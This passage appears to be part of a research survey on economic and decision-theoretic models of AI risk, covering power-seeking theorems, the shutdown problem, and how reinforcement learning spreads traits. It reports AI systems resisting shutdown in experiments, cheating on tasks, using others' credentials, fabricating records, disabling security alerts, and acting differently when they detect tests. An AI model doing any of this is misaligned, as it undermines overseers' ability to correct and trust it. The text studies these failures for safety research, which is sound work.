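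Language models provide a partial test of whether trained systems have stable preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave models forced choices between states of the world. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices better. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found significant incoherence even in the most capable models, and no sign that coherence increases with capability. The results may be compatible, since a utility function can fit most of a model's answers and still leave many contradictions. In the later study, models that had time to reason were less incoherent. Agents that do long tasks usually reason before they act, so they may be closer to the theory than answers given without reasoning suggest.

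### Does almost every goal favour power?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalised the third step of the classic argument. In its model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. For example, an agent that values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones might be able either to accept shutdown, a single permanent state, or to stay on and settle in any of three others. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so in the other 18 the agent does best to stay on. If there were 99 other states, staying on would be best in 99 percent of cases.

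In this model, the power of a state is roughly the best reward an agent could get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one outcome has a power of 1/2, one that leads to a choice of two has 2/3, and one that leads to a choice of three has 3/4. Keeping options open tends to bring more power and to be optimal, but Turner and colleagues give examples in which the action that brings more power is less often the best one.

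Real systems don't choose optimally, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to any decision-maker whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, as long as changing its settings could direct it toward different outcomes.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that counting states is the wrong way to predict behaviour. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the outside world has three, the best state is in Dreamland in ten cases out of 13. If counting states predicted behaviour, we might therefore be able to neutralise a dangerous AI by telling it about Dreamland. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would notice that all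 the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

Training also doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of reassigning the values would make him a criminal of some kind. This doesn't show that he was likely to become a criminal, because his values weren't assigned at random.

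Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to take training into account by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that modern systems generalise better than this assumption implies. A model that has learnt not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes.

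Even random desires may lead to less power-seeking than the theorems suggest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. The biases can be small. Suppose the agent can choose A, D, or a coin toss between B and C, and its utility for each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The toss is the best option 29 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent each for A and D, because averaging two utilities makes an extreme value less likely.

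The biases can also conflict. An act that opens up more choices makes the future less predictable, and Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

That conclusion assumes that how much an agent likes one possible world is no evidence of how much it likes another. This assumption looks wrong for real goals. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will value a world with 1,001 of them almost exactly as much as one with 1,000. Critics add that comparing particular plans can hide convergence. If each of 100 plans is equally likely to be the best, and 90 of them begin with getting money, the agent will probably begin by getting money.

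In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards preserving desires. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This argument seems inadequate for an agent that plans ahead, because such an agent still has the old goal when it decides whether to allow the change.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but is often of little use for predicting what an agent will do, because nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, control of a bank gives more power than control of a laboratory to an agent that wants to buy things, but less to one that wants to cure a disease. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a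 good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because it could control both.

An agent can also want power without being willing to do anything to get it. Most people find money useful but don't rob banks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states likewise seek power without obliterating every competitor, partly because they may place some value on the welfare of foreigners. The classic argument therefore needs the further premise that the AI cares so little about people that almost any gain in power outweighs the harm to them. Whether training produces such an AI is an empirical question that can't be settled by theorems about rational choice.

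### Why a useful agent might interfere with its off switch

If an AI turned out to have bad goals, people could try to switch it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper show why this is hard.

In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. Suppose it values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press it, so the agent's expected utility is 7. Trying to stop people cuts that chance to 10 percent and raises its expected utility to 9.4. With the two values reversed, the agent would try to bring about its own shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose.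 Thornley's proof doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility, only to meet weaker conditions, including that it thinks one step ahead and has no objection to interfering with the button as such.

This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent with complete preferences will usually have such a preference. Thornley's example is an AI that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long life. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short life to 2 in a long one. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six pairs and must have a preference in at least 30.

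The third theorem describes a trade-off in which more patient agents can do more useful work but will also give up more to keep running. For example, an AI that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 at this one will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

Developers could try to train an aversion to interfering with the button. Thornley expects this to be at most part of the solution. The AI might learn to avoid only the tricks that came up in training, and later think of a decoy button or a misleading argument. The aversion might also be too weak, since a penalty of 20 units won't deter an AI that gains 21 by staying on. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the governance of AI agents, cites an argument by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon that the penalty should be infinitely larger than anything the agent could gain from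 its tasks. This would break the continuity condition, and the agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make an accidental violation slightly less likely.

Thorstad replies that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that people expect harm, and an agent that cares about the harm may then prefer to stop. That is plausible for an agent with mostly good intentions, but the shutdown button is there for cases in which alignment has failed. If an agent doesn't care about the harm, learning of it gives the agent no reason to stop.

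Tests on real models are hard to interpret. Thorstad discusses one by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When that instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4 also fell to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the prompt explained how to shut down. Unclear instructions seem to account for much of the behaviour, although Grok 4's 72 percent fits that explanation less well. The models had nothing important at stake, so the test can't show what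 they would do if they did.

### Agents that do not compare long lives with short ones

Thornley's own proposed solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness by training AI to have preferences only between lives ("trajectories") of the same length. The fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both lives are short or both are long, but it would not rank the short life against the long one in any of the 36 mixed pairs.

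In practice an agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it will then prefer X to Y whenever

$$\sum_l u(X\mid l)>\sum_l u(Y\mid l),$$

where $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear. Suppose that blocking the button costs the fact-finder enough effort to discover one fact:

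| | Facts in a short life | Facts in a long life | Chance of a short life | Expected facts | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 10 | 50% | 6.5 | 13 |
| Block it | 2 | 9 | 10% | 8.3 | 11 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts blocks the shutdown button, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone, much like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. If blocking used no resources, both options would score the same and Thornley's agent might block the button by chance. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore assume that resisting shutdown always uses some resources.

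The same paper describes the first attempt to train such agents. They move around a small grid collecting coins, with a limited number of moves and a button that gives them extra ones. Each agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns it

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ is how often it has already chosen a life of this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of that length, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that chose the long life in round 1 gets 95 percent of the normal reward if it does so again in round 2, and 105 percent if it switches. Because it can't remember what it did, its best policy is to choose each length half the time, and to collect as much as it can either way.

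In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated this with neural networks, which they trained with two standard algorithms (PPO and A2C) and tested on new grids. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. Below, "usefulness" is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of life it chose. "Neutrality" is 1 if the agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

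| Agents | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Neural networks, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Neural networks, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The neural networks even became more useful. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

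A further test more closely resembled real shutdown resistance. In 100 scenarios, the language model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, although leaving the overseer alone gave a higher reward for any given shutdown time. The ordinary version chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time and the neutral version 47 percent, a large drop, but Thornley's formula predicts zero. A rate near one half looks more like a model that has learnt to choose at random than one that has learnt not to give up reward for extra time before shutdown. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested directly whether the training produces the behaviour that the formula describes.

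Thorstad objects that neutrality sacrifices value, since an agent can often do more good with a longer life. In one of the written scenarios, a short life allows a coin worth 2 and a long life a coin worth 4. The ordinary model always takes the 4 and the neutral one averages about 3, yet both get the maximum usefulness score. If the larger coin were worth 100, a perfectly neutral model would still miss it half the time. Thornley expects that neutral agents will also be useful in the everyday sense when the length of their lives is uncertain, but the grid experiments don't test this.

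### A robot that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for safety in the agent's doubts about its goal. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the human decide. If $U$ is the value of the action to the human, these three choices are worth

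$$E[U],\qquad 0,\qquad E[\max(U,0)].$$

For a robot that can act at once, do nothing or ask a human first, asking never has a lower expected value than the other two options, because a rational human allows the action only when it is good. Suppose the robot assigns an 80 percent chance to the action being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, and asking has an expected value of 8.

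However, people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $8-12\varepsilon$, so the robot should ask only if $\varepsilon$ is below one third. The original analysis assumed particular distributions for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, which Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered unrealistic. Their paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, solves the game for arbitrary distributions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch, and that a robot facing a fallible human leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

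Thornley and colleagues object that this robot already has the goal of maximising the human's utility, so the method seems to require a solution to the alignment problem. A robot whose only goal was to make paperclips would learn nothing relevant to that goal from a person's wish to stop it. Thornley's neutral agents are meant to allow shutdown even if they have the wrong goals, so they are a better safeguard if the training works.

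A robot can also become less deferential as it learns. If the human is wrong 5 percent of the time, the robot in the example stops asking once it is more than about 97 percent sure that its action is good. A robot that has watched people for years may well become that confident. If its confidence is misplaced, it will act without asking when the human would have been right to stop it.

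## How does this work differ from technical alignment research?

Economists who model AI risk usually take the difficulty of alignment as given and work out what people should or will do about it. Technical alignment researchers try to measure or reduce that difficulty in actual systems.

| | Economic and decision-theoretic models | Technical alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Choices by planners, firms, states or idealised agents | Trained AI systems and the methods that produce them |
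| Inputs | Payoffs, discount rates, a probability of catastrophe | Models, training data, compute, benchmarks |
| Outputs | A budget, a launch date, an equilibrium, a rule | A training method, a monitoring tool, a measured failure rate |
| Tests | Changing the assumptions, sometimes comparing with market data or behaviour in games | Running the system on new tasks and trying the method on other models |

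The two kinds of work also fail differently. If Jones's model starts from the wrong level of risk, the algebra still holds and a reader can put in another number, but changing an assumption won't fix a training method that stops working on a larger model. Some research belongs to both kinds. Thornley proved theorems about which agents interfere with their off switch, then helped to train small agents that lack the complete preferences one of those theorems requires.

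### How much safety does research buy?

Many of the economic models need to know how much less likely a catastrophe becomes as safety work progresses. They represent this in different ways:

- Fudenberg and Koh let the level of capability that people can safely handle rise at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do.
- Gan treats safety as a stock of knowledge $S$ and makes the hazard proportional to $e^{-S}$, so adding 0.69 to $S$ halves the danger.
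- Jones uses a curve that gives the remaining risk for each level of spending.

None of them took the crucial number from an experiment. The nearest thing to one comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and get back its scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

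$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

If a model was honest in 60 percent of cases before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on those the agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents running for that long cost about $130 at $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

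Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. About 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 runs also involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

Still, spending money quickly produced measurable progress, which carried over to larger models. Gan's stock of knowledge depends on that kind of transfer. In an early trial on a much more capable system, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found a different kind of transfer. When they trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health and education that called for truthfulness,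 fairness and similar traits, behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside those areas.

But the agents needed good measures to optimise. When Chen and colleagues let them optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Extra funding may therefore help little where researchers can't yet measure the failure they care about.

Much safety research has no benchmark, so somebody has to judge whether a proposal is any good. Suppose that in every pair of proposals, one would work and the other wouldn't. A judge who picks the right one 60 percent of the time finds 60 useful projects in 100 pairs, while a coin toss would find about 50. A larger budget can pay for many more proposals without improving anyone's ability to choose among them. Comparing the judge's choices with those of experts would be of limited help, because the experts' choices are also opinions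 about which project would help more.

AI systems that do research could also do worse work on safety than on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists sabotage by a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, among the ways automated alignment research could fail.

In an economic model, how much worse an AI does safety research matters more than why. Suppose an AI completes 80 of 100 coding tasks when they are for capabilities research, but only 50 of 100 equally hard ones when they are for safety research. The same compute then produces three-eighths less safety work. If the productivity of all safety research in Gan's scenario fell by that proportion, it would be 0.63 of the fitted value, below the 0.69 that Gan's plan needs to deliver the promised results on both risk and delay. This is only an illustration, because the number of tasks completed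 doesn't directly measure how much protection the research provides.

Research can make things worse even without sabotage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI-produced research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and so create false confidence. In the earlier example, holding back is worth 100 units and a successful launch 130. If the true risk of catastrophe is 40 percent but flawed research leads a regulator to believe it is 10 percent, the regulator will calculate an expected value of 117 and allow the launch, although its true expected value is 78. Jones's curve cannot represent this case, because in that model more spending never raises the risk.

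### Why a failure rate is not a hazard rate

Benchmarks measure how often a model misbehaves, whereas the economic models need the monthly chance of a catastrophe. For small probabilities, a rough link between misbehaviour and catastrophe is

$$\text{hazard}\approx N\times f\times c,$$

where $N$ is the number of opportunities to misbehave in a month, $f$ is the share of them that the model takes, and $c$ is the chance that one such failure leads to a catastrophe.

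Technical researchers can estimate $f$, the rate at which AI systems fail. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports measurements by the security startup Gray Swan of how often AI agents cheat instead of doing a task. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 4.1 percent. If an agent had a million opportunities to cheat each month, a rate of 0.8 percent would mean 8,000 cheats. If one in a billion cheats led to a catastrophe, the monthly risk of catastrophe would be 0.0008 percent. If one in a million did, it would be 0.8 percent. The measured failure rate is compatible with both, because nobody has data on $c$, the chance that a failure leads to a catastrophe.

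Lowering $f$ doesn't necessarily lower the hazard either. Suppose 10 of the 8,000 cheats could end in disaster and the rest are trivial. A training method that removes nearly all the trivial ones but none of the 10 would greatly improve the benchmark result without reducing the hazard.

Rare failures are also hard to observe. If a model does something terrible once in a million tasks, testers need about three million tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. OpenAI therefore supplements fixed tests and monitoring with auditor agents, which search for situations that make a model misbehave. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. These findings prove such failures are possible, but a deliberate search can't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

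Models may also recognise a test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for ranking models but unreliable for estimating how often each would misbehave, and an economic model needs that estimate.

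### What does a theorem prove?

Both fields also produce theorems. Fudenberg and Koh's results hold for firms whose profits follow a particular formula, and they also depend on smaller modelling choices. Suppose each firm races except when its capability exactly equals the safety threshold, where it slows to the threshold's speed. The firms might stay at the threshold, or they might pass straight through it, because slowing down for a single instant has no effect. Fudenberg and Koh allow both paths and assume that each firm values the situation by whichever path is best for it.

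Formal results about alignment hold for a stipulated learner instead. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) borrows an evolutionary model from Thomas Brennan and the economist Andrew Lo. Copies of an agent choose between a task and a competing objective, and people discard the copies that made the choice they didn't reward that time. If $p$ is how often people reward the task and $f$ is the share of copies that choose it, a simple version has a long-run growth rate, up to a constant, of

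$$p\ln f+(1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest at $f=p$. If people reward the task 80 percent of the time, selection favours agents that choose it 80 percent of the time. Agents that always chose it would die out the first time people rewarded the alternative.

The result holds only if all the copies face the same situation at once. If each copy faced its own independent situation, some would survive in every generation, and selection would favour choosing the task every time. The mathematics is sound in both cases, so the result's relevance depends on which case is more like the way companies train and replace models.

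### How traits spread during training

That question is easier to test than its economic counterpart, because researchers can train a model and observe the result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make some traits more common during this process.

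A separate paper works out the basic mechanism of such selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

$T$ is the average level of a trait, $s$ is how strongly a particular answer shows it, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that answer. The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. A second term appears if the way of scoring the trait changes during training.

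Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user. A training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.5 and of all others by 0.875, perhaps because the flattering answers are more accurate. The share of flattering answers then rises to 30 percent, although nobody rewarded flattery itself.

Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. With four options, a guess is right only a quarter of the time, so a model that is poor at arithmetic could easily earn reward by following the hints. The equation closely tracked the change. However, calculating $\omega$ requires the model from both before and after the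 step, so the equation explains a change that has already happened, and forecasting a change requires a further theory about what training will favour.

*Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy model to make such a forecast. More varied training should make the trained model more likely to be reward-seeking, which means that it reasons about how to earn reward and acts on that reasoning. If 1,000 practice attempts are all at one task, a trick specific to that task has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick has only ten chances, but all 1,000 attempts may still reinforce a strategy of pleasing the grader.

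In the toy model, the forecast holds under two main conditions. Reward-seeking must give an advantage on average, and it must carry over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The toy model also assumes that improving at a task in the ordinary way never helps an AI that reasons about reward, an assumption the toy model's creator calls "probably pretty unrealistic".

Some evidence comes from a real training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that the model reasoned more about its grader as the run went on, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). This supports the idea that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking, but testing the forecast about variety would require comparing runs with more and less varied tasks.

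Researchers can test claims about training by experimenting on small models, and *Physics of RL* outlines such experiments, but nobody can rerun the rivalry between the United States and China with different payoffs. However, even a well-tested law of training would not be enough to predict whether a company will act on it when a rival is close behind.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

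Alignment researchers have also borrowed ideas from economics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared a reward function to an employment contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every circumstance. Real contracts are nearly always incomplete because people can't foresee every circumstance and courts can't check everything.

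Their example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path and the reward function doesn't mention vases, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, because law, custom and common sense supply what the instructions leave out. OpenAI describes a similar failure in one of its agents. A user told the agent not to send Slack messages, and it disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications.

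The comparison explains why flawed reward functions are normal, not just the result of careless engineering. It also brings in a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong bonus for that part may do harm. Suppose a worker divides ten hours between output, which the employer can measure, and care, which it can't, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. With a bonus for output, the worker spends all ten hours on output, and the total value is about 3.2. With a flat wage, a conscientious worker might split the time evenly and produce about 4.5.

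The analogy fails for the flat wage. A flat wage works because the worker already has some idea of what a good job looks like, whereas a flat reward gives reinforcement learning nothing to learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed building AI that can work out which unstated terms a community would read into an instruction. Language models now pick up much of this knowledge from human writing, but that doesn't guarantee they will act on it.

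### The AI as an employee

Principal-agent models describe someone (the principal) who delegates work to an agent with different interests and better information. Suppose effort costs a worker 1 unit and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent, and the employer can see only whether the project succeeded. A bonus $b$ for success makes effort worthwhile if

$$0.8b-1\ge0.4b,$$

so $b$ must be at least 2.5. The worker then earns 2 on average for effort that costs 1. Economists call the extra unit an agency rent, the price of not being able to watch. Better monitoring would reduce it, which gives one reason to invest in tools for observing what AI agents do.

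In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to question fears of an AI catastrophe. In these models, a principal may lose something to a better-informed agent but doesn't lose everything, and Hanson saw no sign that smarter agents make the problem catastrophically worse. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined his argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found that economists had rarely modelled agents much more capable than their principals, and that the models usually assume someone can enforce the contract. The bonus of 2.5 motivates the worker because the worker can't take the employer's money. An AI that could seize 100 units would have no reason to care about the bonus. The literature is therefore more informative about AI agents in a functioning economy than about whether they could overthrow it.

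The analogy also misses some advantages that developers have. Unlike an employer, who has to take an employee's preferences as given, a developer can try to change an AI's preferences through training. The developer can also put copies of the AI in the same situation thousands of times to see what they do.

### Whose preferences?

Both analogies start with one principal, but an AI system with a billion users has to deal with people who disagree. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has studied this problem since 1951, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

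Developers often combine people's preferences without deliberately choosing a method. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a single score to all their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer's score depends on how many alternatives each person ranks below it.

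Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins with 140 points to 120 for A, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore determine what the system learns to say.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should choose openly whose views count and how to combine them. But AI training differs from an election, which has a known electorate and a short list of candidates. A small group of paid raters often stands in for everybody, and the system must then answer questions that none of them saw. The system also doesn't always need a single winner, since it can give different users different answers, which avoids some of the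 conflict that Arrow's theorem describes. Even a fair voting rule only picks a target, and getting a trained system to pursue it is still a technical problem.

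## How do researchers in other fields judge this work?

Readers from different fields look for different things in the same model. One example is Jones's result that a planner might run a dangerous AI for 40 years. An economist will ask what makes the planner stop, and whether data support the chosen curvature of the utility function and value of life. A philosopher will look for the premises, such as that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves. An AI researcher will ask whether the danger from real systems builds up at a steady yearly rate. An official needs a conclusion that still holds when the invented numbers change.

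### What happened at the journals

According to Growiec, *The Economics of p(doom)* met with interest and no real opposition at conferences, but seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. One of them, *Futures*, which publishes interdisciplinary work on the future, replied that the topic was outside its scope. An eighth journal sent the paper to referees and then rejected it.

The referees' first complaint was that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replies that they have to be subjective, because there are no past cases of humanity losing control of a superhuman AI. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on a particular probability, since even a very small one usually justifies more spending on safety. This answers the objection to any single figure for the risk, but it doesn't address the estimate of how much the spending would reduce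 that risk, which is equally subjective.

One referee also found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract, with no practical way to implement them. Growiec answers that nobody has solved alignment, so no such method exists. That answer seems fair for a theoretical paper, although a reader still can't tell from the definitions whether a given system is corrigible.

The third objection was that the paper treats an AI takeover as irreversible. Growiec answers with a joke about film heroes who beat the machines, but the model could easily include recovery. If people regained control in a fifth of the bad cases, the probability of doom would fall by a fifth, from 18.75 to 15 percent in the earlier example where all four probabilities were one half. This would only slightly weaken the case for safety spending.

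The paper's oddest feature is a scaling choice that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption when the curvature is 2. None of the reported objections is about this choice, though it would have been a stronger reason to ask for changes.

This is one author's account of a rejection, and the referees have not given their side. Growiec suggests that journals prefer empirical work, even though data on AI are out of date by the time anyone publishes them, and that editors may find extinction too frightening to consider. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is speculation. Another researcher told Growiec that about ten of their own papers on transformative AI had passed peer review, after many rejections.

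Work on the subject has also appeared in some of the economics profession's most prominent venues. Jones published *The A.I. Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a leading journal for short papers. Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, which cites Growiec and Prettner, became a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an invited volume from the NBER. Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented their model in January 2025 at the main annual meeting of American economists, in a session on policy for transformative AI. However, the economics index RePEc lists only working-paper versions of Growiec and Prettner's paper.

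Growiec attributes the difference partly to Jones's reputation. Jones's paper also uses a simpler model and an estimate of the value of life based on decades of research, so the comparison can't show how much reputation mattered.

### Reviews that anyone can read

The Unjournal, which mainly covers economics and social science, pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their evaluations without accepting or rejecting the paper. In its *Written Evaluation guidelines*, it asks evaluators for a percentile score relative to serious recent work in the same area, so 50 means average and 80 means the top fifth.

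Evaluators have scored several papers on AI and catastrophic risk:

| Paper | Overall scores |
|---|---|
| *Existential Risk and Growth* | 95, 68 |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* | 92, 80 |
| The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk | 80, 75 |
| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | 80, 71 |
| A survey on safety practices for AGI companies | 75, 70 |
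| A comparison of spending on emergency foods and on AGI safety | 80, 65, 40 |

The average across all the papers The Unjournal has evaluated is 75, so most of these papers scored at least as well as empirical work on health or development. But The Unjournal selects papers it expects to matter, and an average far above 50 suggests that it picks good papers, its evaluators are generous, or both.

The economists Seth Benzell and Ioannis Bournakis evaluated *Existential Risk and Growth*, and Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues (2024) published their scores in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Each also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the right score. The two ranges, 80 to 99 and 60 to 70, don't overlap. RePEc also lists a response by Aschenbrenner and Trammell. The evaluations date from July 2024, before the paper's 2025 revision. In January 2026, The Unjournal still listed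 the paper as unpublished in any peer-reviewed journal.

The written reports on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, show in more detail what economists look for. The chapter is about growth, not catastrophe, but it examines how a few assumptions about automation determine whether output rises steadily or explodes. In a report for The Unjournal, Benzell praised the model but objected that people in it always save the same share of income.

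Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. Only workers save, and they save a quarter of their pay, so total saving is 15. Automation then raises output to 110 but cuts workers' pay to 44, so saving falls to 11. The economy has less to invest and may eventually become poorer. In a model that fixes saving at 15 percent of output, saving would rise to 16.5, so the model rules out this decline by assumption.

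Philip Trammell, the other evaluator, called the chapter the best economics paper so far on its subject, but he found an error in one of its proofs. The chapter had already appeared in an NBER book, and its authors have since posted a corrected proof. Publication in an important venue and praise from a reviewer therefore don't guarantee that the mathematics is right.

### When experts agree in principle

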